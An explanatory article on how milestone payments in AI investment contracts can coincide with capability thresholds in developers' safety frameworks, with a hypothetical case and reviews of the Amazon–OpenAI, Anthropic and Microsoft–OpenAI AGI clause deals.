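# When financial contracts and AI safety policies use the same capability thresholds

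## Milestone payments, safety thresholds and how they can coincide

A milestone payment is a transfer of money, shares or rights that happens only if a stated event occurs. Start-up investors and drug companies have long used such payments, and some investors in artificial intelligence now tie them to how capable a developer's models become. Many AI developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which model abilities require which safeguards. A payment and a safety duty have a shared trigger if the same event or measurement releases the payment and brings the duty into force.

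An investor must pay a hypothetical AI developer, Calder, $5 billion on the day one of its models scores 80 out of 100 on an agreed test. Calder's safety framework requires new safeguards at the same score on the same test. Before selling access to the model, the company must have better security against theft and tighter control over what customers can do with it. The thresholds coincide by accident, because a well-known test with a round score suited both the finance team, which wanted proof of progress, and the safety team, which wanted a warning of danger.

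### Ways of holding money back

The $5 billion could take several legal forms. They differ in who collects the money and in who runs the company while everyone waits.

The simplest form of milestone payment is a tranche, an instalment of an investment that the investor releases only when a condition is met. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal Documents* (2025) gives the example of a $10 million investment in which the company receives $5 million at the start and another $5 million if it reaches a milestone, such as $10 million in annual recurring revenue or approval for a drug. The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for American venture investors, added terms of this kind to its model contracts that month (NVCA, 2025). Foley & Lardner's lawyers say the structure is moving from drug companies into technology start-ups and leading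 to more disputes. If Calder's $5 billion is a tranche, Calder receives the money, and its managers control the training of the model that must meet the condition.

A warrant is a right to buy a set number of shares at a fixed price, and it may become usable only in steps, as the holder meets milestones. Suppose a chip supplier whose shares trade at $200 gives Calder a warrant to buy 25 million of them at one cent each once a model scores 80. The warrant is also worth about $5 billion, but its value changes with the supplier's share price until Calder sells the shares.

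In an earnout, the buyer of a company pays the former owners part of the price later, if the business meets agreed targets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (2026) lists revenue and profit among the usual targets, along with events such as regulatory approval. If a larger firm had bought Calder on these terms, the founders would be hoping for an 80, and their new employer would have to pay them if Calder achieved it. An earnout can motivate sellers who stay to run the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Enduring Allure and Perennial Pitfalls of Earnouts*, but it often just postpones the argument about price until after the sale.

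Contingent value rights serve the same purpose when the company being bought has public shareholders. Each shareholder receives a security that pays if a stated event, often a drug approval, happens by a deadline. Gibson Dunn's *Contingent Value Rights* (2026) found them in fewer than 10% of biopharma takeovers worth $1–25 billion before 2019, and in 23–33% each year since 2023. The holders usually play no part in bringing the event about. The buyer does that work, and owes nothing if the event happens even a day late. A payment tied to a capability may therefore give the party that owes it a reason to delay.

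Conditional payments are also used outside takeovers. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 American venture investments from the late 1980s and the 1990s. In almost 15% of them, the investors paid only part of the money at the start, and in two cases only 5% of it. One condition they found, similar to Calder's, gave employees full rights to their shares when the company released a second major version of its product with significant new functions.

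### Why investors stage their money

On signing day nobody knows whether Calder can build a model that scores 80, and Calder's founders know more about the odds than the investor does. Paying in stages lets the investor wait for evidence and stop if it chooses. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) describes the withheld money as an exit option, which saves resources because the investor can close a hopeless project early. Gompers, in a 1995 paper on 794 venture-backed firms, found that investors gather information at intervals and keep the right to cut off companies that are unlikely to go public. A conditional payment can also settle a disagreement. If the founders are sure the model will score 80 and the investor doubts it, the founders value a promise of $5 billion at nearly the full sum, while the investor expects it to cost little.

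Investors also stage payments as an incentive. Bienz and Hirsch summarise a model by the economists Wang and Zhou in which the threat of losing the next instalment makes an entrepreneur work harder throughout. This reason matters more for safety than the others because the investor is paying Calder to hurry, which an investor who stages money in order to learn does not need. If the stated event is a level of ability, Calder has an incentive to hurry towards that level.

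Investors can stage their money without writing a trigger into the contract. Bienz and Hirsch distinguish milestone financing, where the first contract fixes the events that release later money, from round financing, where the parties negotiate each instalment afresh. In their sample of 290 German firms, investors staged the money in 70% of the cases with usable data. Of the staged deals, 59% used rounds alone, 17% milestones alone and 24% a mixture. A reviewer looking for a capability clause in a deal financed only by rounds will find none, even though the founders may know which test result the next investor is waiting for.

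### The if-then form of a safety framework

Safety frameworks consist largely of conditional promises of the form "if the model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place." X is the capability threshold. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, adds a promise to delay releasing the model, or developing it further, until the safeguards are ready. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious user through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success. Y requires that even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work.

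By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks of this general kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers.

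A payment and a safety duty usually need different amounts of proof. Calder's investor will want to see the 80 before paying, but a safety duty can begin earlier, when there is only doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. The Carnegie primer recommends a buffer for the same reason, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the ability is near. A contract and a safety policy can therefore name the same level and still take effect months apart. It is safer for the safeguards to fall due before the payment.

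### Three degrees of overlap

The closest and most easily spotted overlap occurs when payment and safeguards depend on the same measurement, as Calder's do. This requires a safety framework with a numerical threshold. Most frameworks describe their thresholds in words, though METR names xAI and Magic as two developers that rely heavily on benchmark scores. This kind of overlap also includes thresholds set at different scores on the same test. If the payment falls due at 80 and the safeguards are required at 85, Calder can collect the payment before it has to put the safeguards in place. If the scores are reversed, it has to deal with the safeguards first.

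More often, the two documents will probably measure the same ability in different ways. For example, Calder's investor might pay when a model completes most of a set of week-long programming jobs without help, while Calder's framework requires safeguards once a model can do the work of an AI researcher. The two texts share almost no wording, so a lawyer comparing them could easily miss the connection. Someone who builds AI tests would see it at once, because a model that can program unaided for a week has come a good part of the way to automating AI research. That ability is a standard concern in safety frameworks, and investors would also pay a great deal for it.

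The loosest kind of overlap is between different quantities that rise together. A contract may pay on revenue, which tends to grow as models become more capable but also depends on prices, competitors and the sales force. Venture investors seem to like such conditions. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, about 17% of the investments had terms that depended on financial results, against 9% for non-financial ones. This kind of overlap has no clear limit, since almost any payment to an AI company rises with the capability of its models. A workable test is whether obeying the safety framework would delay, reduce or forfeit the payment. If Calder earns $5 billion for reaching a sales target by December, and its framework keeps the new model off the market until February, the contract penalises caution even though it doesn't mention capability.

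### Speed pressure and reporting pressure

Suppose Calder's best model scores 76 in October and the investor's promise expires on 31 December. Calder can buy more computing time, train for longer and move engineers from security work to training. In December the model scores 80, and the score accurately reflects its ability. The deadline has created speed pressure, a reason to reach the level sooner. This pressure causes harm when the model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready, which is more likely if the pressure also drew people and money away from the safeguards. If Calder had finished the safeguards in September, reaching 80 early would be much less of a problem.

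Reporting pressure can change the level people record even when the model stays the same. A test score depends partly on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. The Carnegie primer explains that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after better prompting, further training or access to tools, while a model that seems to have it may only have memorised similar problems. Calder's model might score 74 if its testers are careless and 82 if they are thorough.

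When an investor can stop funding between instalments, the entrepreneur has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models this behaviour and calls it window dressing. Bienz and Hirsch add that it becomes more likely the softer the information is, meaning the harder it is to verify. Whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon is a matter of judgement, so it is more exposed to this kind of pressure than a count of patents.

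In Cornelli and Yosha's model, the entrepreneur wants only to look good. Calder has reason to look good to its investor but also to look harmless under its own safety framework. If both rely on a single measurement, the same score cannot be high for the investor and low for the safety team. The five-billion-dollar payment will normally give Calder more reason to seek a high score, and to that extent it encourages candour about a dangerous ability. Separate measurements remove this check. Calder could put its best engineers on the investor's test and little effort into the safety test, then report success on the first and a comfortable safety margin on the second without stating anything false. Rewriting a contract so that it no longer names the safety test may therefore make the reporting problem worse.

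The two pressures also need different remedies. An independent tester makes it harder to distort a result but does not slow a company that is racing to achieve a genuine one. A later deadline gives the company less reason to rush, but it may still be tempted to distort the result. To discourage window dressing, Cornelli and Yosha proposed a security that the investor can convert into a large share of the company when results look good, so an entrepreneur who exaggerates the results risks giving away much of the business. Their theoretical model of venture finance does not cover an entrepreneur who gains by looking weak.

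### Who should check, and in what order

Company counsel are best placed to find an overlap because they can read both the contract and the safety framework, but they will need technical help unless the two documents use the same test. Investors should check for an overlap before they sign, because a safety pause can delay the event they are paying for. *Milestone Money* (Kapen, 2025) notes that the NVCA's new terms suggest certification by the board, or validation by a third party, as objective ways to establish that a company has met a milestone. This poses a particular difficulty for boards, because a board that certifies the investor's milestone may also oversee the safety framework, and so take part in both decisions about the same model. Outside evaluators should know whether a payment depends on their score. Regulators can read the published frameworks, but seldom the contracts.

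For any of them, this order saves work, because a contract that shows no overlap after the third check rarely needs the rest:

1. Find every event that releases money, shares or rights. Note who receives them, who pays and whether there is a deadline.
2. See whether anyone could test for the event as the contract defines it, or whether it rests on a contested term such as "artificial general intelligence".
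3. Read what the safety framework requires at or near the same level, and when.
4. Work out which way the payments push once they are all added together, including any that reward delay.
5. Ask who runs the test, with how much elicitation, and how far the score could move while the model stayed the same.
6. Compare the terms with milestone payments in drug development, where companies have lived with them for much longer.
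7. Establish who makes the determination, the formal decision that a model has reached the milestone or threshold, and what happens if the other side disagrees.
8. Look at other industries in which a payment and a safety rule had one trigger.
9. Only then redraft, starting with the terms under which a careful developer would lose money.

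## What AI financing deals actually pay for

Announcements of AI investments usually lead with one large figure, but the events that release the money are set out in a contract few people read. They concern four things: what a model can do, how much computing capacity a supplier has delivered, how much someone has earned or spent, and corporate changes such as a stock-market listing. Only the first ties payment directly to capability. Apart from Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, none of the large deals described here openly names a model's ability as a trigger, though one may do so in a passage the public cannot read.

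### Reading Amazon's contract with OpenAI

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice that an American listed company files after a major event, describes two purchases. Amazon would buy $15 billion of preferred shares on 31 March, subject to closing conditions, and another $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The contract for the second purchase is a fifteen-page letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026).

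The purchase clause uses "may" for purchases Amazon can choose to make and "shall" for those it must make. Before a listing, Amazon may buy any number of the shares at any time. It must buy all the remaining shares in two cases. If OpenAI sends a "Mandatory Funding Notice", the purchase is due five business days later. If OpenAI gives notice of a listing, the purchase is due four weeks after that notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later.

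The price is the same in every case, about $688 a share. If OpenAI's shares are worth more than that, Amazon has a reason to buy early and the milestone hardly matters. If they are worth less, Amazon would rather wait, and OpenAI has the most to gain from declaring that it has reached the milestone.

In the public text, Amazon replaced the definition of "Mandatory Funding Event" with three asterisks in brackets. OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and if it is late, Amazon's deadline is extended by the same number of days. OpenAI therefore makes the first determination of whether the event has occurred. The visible clauses mention no test or outside assessor, though the missing definition could include both.

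The conditions for payment matter as much as the milestones. Even after OpenAI reaches a milestone, Amazon need not buy if OpenAI has agreed to sell itself, is insolvent or lacks a required regulatory approval. Another condition concerns "Specified Events". Amazon also withheld the definition of that term, along with two conditions about commercial agreements. If a long suspension of a product counted as a Specified Event, a safety pause could block the $35 billion even after OpenAI had reached the milestone, but the term may equally have nothing to do with safety.

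Amazon's obligation expires on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement on cloud services ends. GeekWire points out that this agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know what could end it.

### The reported AGI condition

While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on a listing or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities. Its reporters cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that AGI was also the milestone in the signed deal.

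OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not deny this in a CNBC (2026) interview on the day of the announcement, though he is often taken to have done so. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who was interviewed with him, said only that the second tranche would come "when certain milestones are met". The interviewer asked whether the new deals contained "AGI term limits" like the one in Microsoft's contract, and Altman replied that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire read this as a signal that Amazon's contract had no AGI clause, but Altman had ruled out only deals that end at AGI, which are very different from deals that pay out at AGI.

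The press reports are therefore more persuasive than the supposed denial, and some version of AGI was probably among the milestones. The parties could have defined AGI by a test result, a profit figure or a vote of OpenAI's board. The definition matters because a test result would make the milestone a capability threshold, while a profit figure would make it a financial target, even if the contract called it AGI.

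### What released the $35 billion

Amazon paid long before the deadline. It bought $13.7 billion of the shares in the second quarter of 2026 and the other $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026). By 31 July, when Amazon filed its quarterly report, OpenAI had the full $50 billion and had still not listed. Amazon does not say in the filing which milestone, if any, released the money.

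The best available explanation is that no milestone triggered Amazon's payment. The Financial Times reported that neither condition had occurred, according to 张's Chinese summary, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. The newspaper's sources said Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal.

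The contract supports this account. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within days. Amazon instead bought them in two portions, and the most natural explanation is that it used its right to buy at any time. The best-known capability trigger in AI finance, if it existed, probably never released any money. It could still have influenced OpenAI between February and July, when OpenAI could not be sure that Amazon would pay early.

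### Google's and Amazon's money for Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two large investors whose payments depend on milestones. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion conditional. Anthropic disclosed the condition in October, when it filed its contracts with its application to list its shares. The $30 billion depends on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, but Anthropic redacted the targets.

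Amazon's money depends on computing capacity, and Anthropic redacted the amounts of capacity as well. Amazon had already invested $8 billion since 2023. In spring 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* puts Amazon's second-quarter purchases at $10 billion, so Amazon has probably begun investing the $20 billion. Without the capacity amounts, outsiders cannot check whether the delivery of capacity triggered that investment.

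Amazon and Google can both influence the events that oblige them to pay. Amazon supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, so Amazon's construction schedule may affect when it owes money. Google sells Claude to its cloud customers, and cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Neither company has an obvious reason to hold Anthropic back, since both profit from its growth, but a reviewer should not assume that the developer alone controls a commercial milestone.

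In the same set of contracts, Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for equipment that Anthropic leases. Anthropic can't draw the notes in cash. Rijo gives the interest rate as 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. A contract can therefore attach a large cost to an event without using the word "milestone", so the definitions of breach and default are worth reading as closely as the payment clauses.

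### Shares in exchange for buying chips

In October 2025 the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. According to AMD's announcement, OpenAI can use the first instalment once it deploys one gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest follow as its purchases grow to six gigawatts. (A gigawatt, here the power the chips draw, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, the last being $600. At that price the whole warrant would be worth about $96 billion.

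AMD added that OpenAI must meet the "technical and commercial milestones" needed to deploy AMD's chips at scale. "Technical" here seems to mean getting the hardware to work in data centres, which OpenAI could do without training a better model. A lawyer searching contracts for the word might mistake it for a capability trigger.

The cloud company Akamai issued a much smaller warrant to Anthropic in September 2026. According to *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the warrant covers about 7.7 million shares, or 5.4% of Akamai. Anthropic earns 40% of the shares with its first payment under one of two newly signed contracts together worth $11.6 billion. It earns another 20% each time its additional spending commitments reach $3 billion, $6 billion and $9 billion. If Anthropic fails to pay what it owes, Akamai can take back the related shares, even after Anthropic has bought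 them.

The two warrants differ most in their exercise price. OpenAI pays almost nothing for AMD's shares, so nearly their whole value is a reward. Anthropic must pay $111.33 for each Akamai share, the average market price over the previous 30 trading days. If the shares rose by $50, Anthropic would make about $77 million on each later instalment in return for committing another $3 billion, and few companies would change their plans for a discount of that size.

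Nvidia once planned to tie its payments to gigawatts as well. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 it instead put $30 billion into the funding round that Amazon had joined. GeekWire lists no per-gigawatt schedule for that money.

Takeover earnouts and staff awards could also depend on what an AI model can do, but there seem to be no public examples. The new class of employee shares in Anthropic's filing has a different kind of condition, under which holders lose the shares if they join a rival. The nearest case is perhaps the award that Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025. Parts of it depend on robot deliveries and driving-software subscriptions, which are measures of sales.

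| Deal | Amount | What releases it | Who decides | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in OpenAI, second part | $35 billion, paid by end of July 2026 | An unnamed milestone, a US listing, or Amazon's own choice | OpenAI gives notice of a milestone or listing; Amazon may buy at any time before a listing | The milestone, the "Specified Events", the commercial conditions |
| Google in Anthropic, conditional part | $30 billion | Revenue targets | Not known | The targets |
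| Amazon in Anthropic, conditional part | Up to $20 billion | Computing capacity | Not known | The quantities of capacity |
| AMD warrant held by OpenAI | 160 million shares at $0.01 | Chips deployed, AMD's share price, technical and commercial milestones | The stock market for the price; otherwise not stated in the announcement | Details of the technical and commercial milestones |
| Akamai warrant held by Anthropic | 7.7 million shares at $111.33 | A first payment, then further spending commitments | Follows from payments and signed orders | Time allowed to make good a missed payment; definition of a competitor |
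| Nvidia's 2025 plan for OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, since replaced | Each gigawatt deployed | Not settled in the announcement | Detailed terms |

### Why companies may black out the trigger

American securities rules let a company remove a passage from a published contract if the company treats the information as private or confidential and the information is not material. Information is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Amazon states on the first page of its letter that the missing passages meet both conditions.

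The trigger for Amazon's $35 billion commitment can count as immaterial because the test concerns investors in the company that files the contract. Amazon's shares were worth about $2.8 trillion, so the commitment came to little more than 1% of its value. Public safety is not part of the test, so a clause that tied payment to a dangerous capability could count as immaterial as easily as a clause about the price of chips.

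Regulators can sometimes get more information. According to Cape Fear Advisors, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power. Some of the terms became public after three rounds of questions. The staff were protecting investors, and there is no sign that they had safety frameworks in mind.

Many contracts are never filed with the regulator. Outsiders can read parts of these deals because Amazon and Akamai are listed companies and Anthropic was applying to become one, but two private companies can agree to a capability milestone without publishing anything. The public record therefore leans towards deals in which a supplier of chips or cloud services is also an investor. These suppliers care about capacity and spending, and a venture fund or a wealthy individual might choose different milestones.

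### Whether the conflict is mostly hypothetical

A sceptic could conclude from the table that there is little to worry about. The public triggers concern revenue, chips, spending and listings. The only reported capability trigger is redacted, and Amazon apparently paid without waiting for it. Investors also have good reasons to prefer commercial triggers, because revenue and chips are easy to count, while the parties could easily disagree about whether AGI has been reached.

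Redactions weaken this argument but do not refute it. Google's redaction hides a number but not the kind of trigger, while the contract between Amazon and OpenAI hides the kind of trigger as well. Two of the largest companies in the industry probably agreed to a capability trigger for $35 billion, and it would have stayed secret without leaks to the press, but this single case does not show that such clauses are common.

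A revenue target can also turn a short safety delay into a very large loss, so the sceptic is wrong to assume that commercial triggers are harmless. Suppose an investor must put $30 billion into Calder if its revenue for the calendar year reaches $60 billion. Calder is on course for $61 billion, including $2 billion from a new model planned for November. If its safety framework delays the release until January, Calder ends the year at $59 billion and loses the $30 billion investment as well as the $2 billion in sales. If the contract instead counted revenue over any twelve consecutive months, Calder would probably get the investment a little later. Google's targets may work either way, but we can't tell which because the contract is redacted.

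Capacity triggers conflict less with caution. Amazon can deliver chips to Anthropic while Anthropic holds back a finished model until its safeguards are ready, so a delayed release need not delay the payment. Capacity triggers still affect safety indirectly, because more chips let a developer train a more capable model. Jassy told CNBC in February that Anthropic was already training the next version of Claude on Amazon's chips. The developer gets the money and the means of reaching a capability threshold together, but the arrangement doesn't reward it for crossing the threshold before it is ready. If payment depended on using the chips rather than just receiving them, a developer that paused training could lose the payment.

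Fixed bills may create more pressure to release a model than any milestone does. Anthropic has committed at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It must pay for the capacity as the suppliers deliver it, even if the capacity goes unused. A company that held back a model for six months would lose the sales and still owe the bills. These obligations are in the purchase contracts, so a reviewer who reads only the investment contracts will miss them.

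The sceptic has a stronger case that the incentive is small. Anthropic must give Google shares or other securities in return for the $30 billion. If it missed the targets, it could try to sell similar shares to somebody else, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. It would then lose the difference between Google's terms and the next-best offer, which could be small while investors are keen. Anthropic already has strong reasons to want revenue, so the milestone probably adds little. The same clause would matter far more to a developer with few other investors and a few months of cash left, but such a company is also less likely to have published its contracts.

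## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, and OpenAI said so publicly. Reaching that milestone would have ended rights that Microsoft already held, whereas a tranche releases an investor's money when a company reaches a milestone. OpenAI could then have used its best technology without owing its largest partner a share.

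### From the Charter to the first licence

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published its Charter, a short statement of principles that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is clear enough for a mission statement, but a contract that depends on it needs to specify more, such as whether "most" refers to hours worked or wages paid, and whether a system that can't do physical work, such as repairing a boiler, could qualify.

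Fifteen months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) lists this wording alongside every later public version. OpenAI came up with the exception for AGI and insisted on it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

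OpenAI later said that the six directors of its non-profit board would decide when it had attained AGI. VentureBeat quotes the company's statement that such a system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The exception therefore seems to have been a safeguard. If OpenAI built a system powerful enough to transform the economy, a non-profit board could decide what to do with it without owing a commercial partner access. But the same board would also be deciding whether OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft had ended. Microsoft could probably accept that while AGI looked remote.

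### The $100 billion definition

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a much more concrete test for AGI. Willison quotes the report as saying that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn that amount.

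The number made the test look more objective than it was. Judging an *ability* to generate $100 billion requires a forecast, which OpenAI's board could have based on a business plan. The forecast would have been hard to defend, though, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The new test protected Microsoft's investment. Microsoft was one of the early investors whose profits made up the $100 billion, so it would lose its rights only when OpenAI was apparently able to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the source was right, the exception was much weaker than OpenAI had publicly described.

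The profit test was a poor safeguard. A model could help criminals break into hospital networks years before it earned $100 billion. A company could also use a model privately to speed up its own research, which might be the most dangerous use of all and would bring in no direct revenue. The board could have argued that such a model was AGI under the Charter's wording, but under the reported wording it would first have had to show how the model could earn $100 billion.

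### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft got a chance to change the terms when OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit company. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish the conversion by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI alone had held the power to decide whether AGI had been reached, which observers saw as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025).

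OpenAI (2025) set out the new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Different rights ended at different moments:

- When OpenAI declared AGI, a limit on Microsoft would lapse. Until then, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, its models had to stay within agreed amounts of computing power.
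- When the panel verified the declaration, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, apart from any earlier amounts still to be paid. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those had already run out in 2030.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host the interface through which other firms' software uses OpenAI's models, lasted "until" AGI. OpenAI did not specify whether that meant the declaration or the verification.
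- Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 whatever happened, and now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

The last phrase is the only mention of safety in the announced terms, and OpenAI did not explain it. The computing limit was more likely meant to protect OpenAI from competition than to serve as a second safety term, even though several governments also use computing power to decide which models need supervision. The agreed amounts were far larger than the computing power used to train leading models at the time, and the limit would have ended when OpenAI announced AGI, when a safety rule would still be needed.

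Under the announced terms, the panel could have rejected a premature declaration, but neither it nor Microsoft could have started the process if OpenAI stayed silent about a model that qualified. This suited Microsoft, which feared a premature declaration. A safety framework mainly needs protection against the opposite mistake, recognising a dangerous ability too late. A reviewer who finds an "independent panel" in a contract should therefore ask who can bring a question to it.

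On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI 2026). They did not reveal the definition, so outsiders still could not tell whether the $100 billion test had survived the October negotiations. If AGI was also among Amazon's redacted milestones, as the press reported, OpenAI then stood to gain from reaching AGI under two contracts.

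### The repeal of April 2026

The clause lasted two more months. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the percentage as 20. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

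The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison took the words about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, as did Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September.

| Version | Trigger | Who decided | What OpenAI gained from a declaration | What Microsoft lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence | AGI, which the Charter defined in words | OpenAI's non-profit board, as OpenAI later explained | Control of AGI systems, free of the licence | Access to those systems |
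| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | The same, though perhaps only for technology developed after 2030 | The same, with the same doubt |
| October 2025, confirmed February 2026 | AGI, with an undisclosed definition | OpenAI declared, a panel verified | An end to the revenue share and to exclusivity | Revenue, exclusivity and research rights |
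| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

### Which way the clause pushed

In every version of the clause before its repeal, a declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations at Microsoft's expense, so OpenAI had a reason to declare and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have let OpenAI keep another $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue it shared at 20%. Microsoft owned about 27% of the restructured company, so its stake might have gained $540 million in value for each $2 billion it lost in payments, which would still have left it far worse off.

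OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, and it had practical reasons not to. It depended on Microsoft for computing power and in October agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If Microsoft had disputed a declaration, OpenAI could have spent years in court against its main supplier. The threat of a declaration was probably more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than an actual one would have been.

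Like Calder's $5 billion, the clause encouraged candour about a strong model, but it also rewarded speed, because building AGI sooner was one way for OpenAI to free itself from Microsoft. The announced terms did not require any safeguards to be ready first.

### The safety duties attached to similar abilities

The Charter also uses the word AGI in a safety promise. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

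The contract and the Charter both used the term AGI, but their triggers were different. The contract's clause depended on what OpenAI had built, while the Charter's promise depended on another developer being close to building AGI and would take effect up to two years before AGI was built. The Charter committed OpenAI to using AGI for everyone's benefit, but did not oblige it to pause if it reached AGI itself.

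A single definition of AGI would still have connected the contract and the Charter. If OpenAI had adopted a loose definition to escape Microsoft's licence, its rivals would also have been closer to AGI by that definition, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing would have taken effect sooner. The reported profit test removed this connection by giving the contract its own definition. OpenAI could then apply the financial definition to Microsoft and the Charter's definition to its rivals, even if the results differed.

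OpenAI's more detailed safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It sets thresholds for particular dangers such as cyberattacks and, since 2025, AI that improves itself, but it has no threshold for AGI. Its thresholds still overlap with the contract's AGI clause, because a system that outperforms people at most valuable work could presumably do a good deal of hacking and AI research.

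### Musk's attempt to have a court decide

Elon Musk also had an interest in whether OpenAI had built AGI. He co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, and later set up a rival developer, xAI. In his first complaint, filed in a California court in February 2024, he argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 model was already AGI and asked the court to rule that it therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. If the court had agreed, a judge would have decided, at a competitor's request, a question that OpenAI had reserved for its board.

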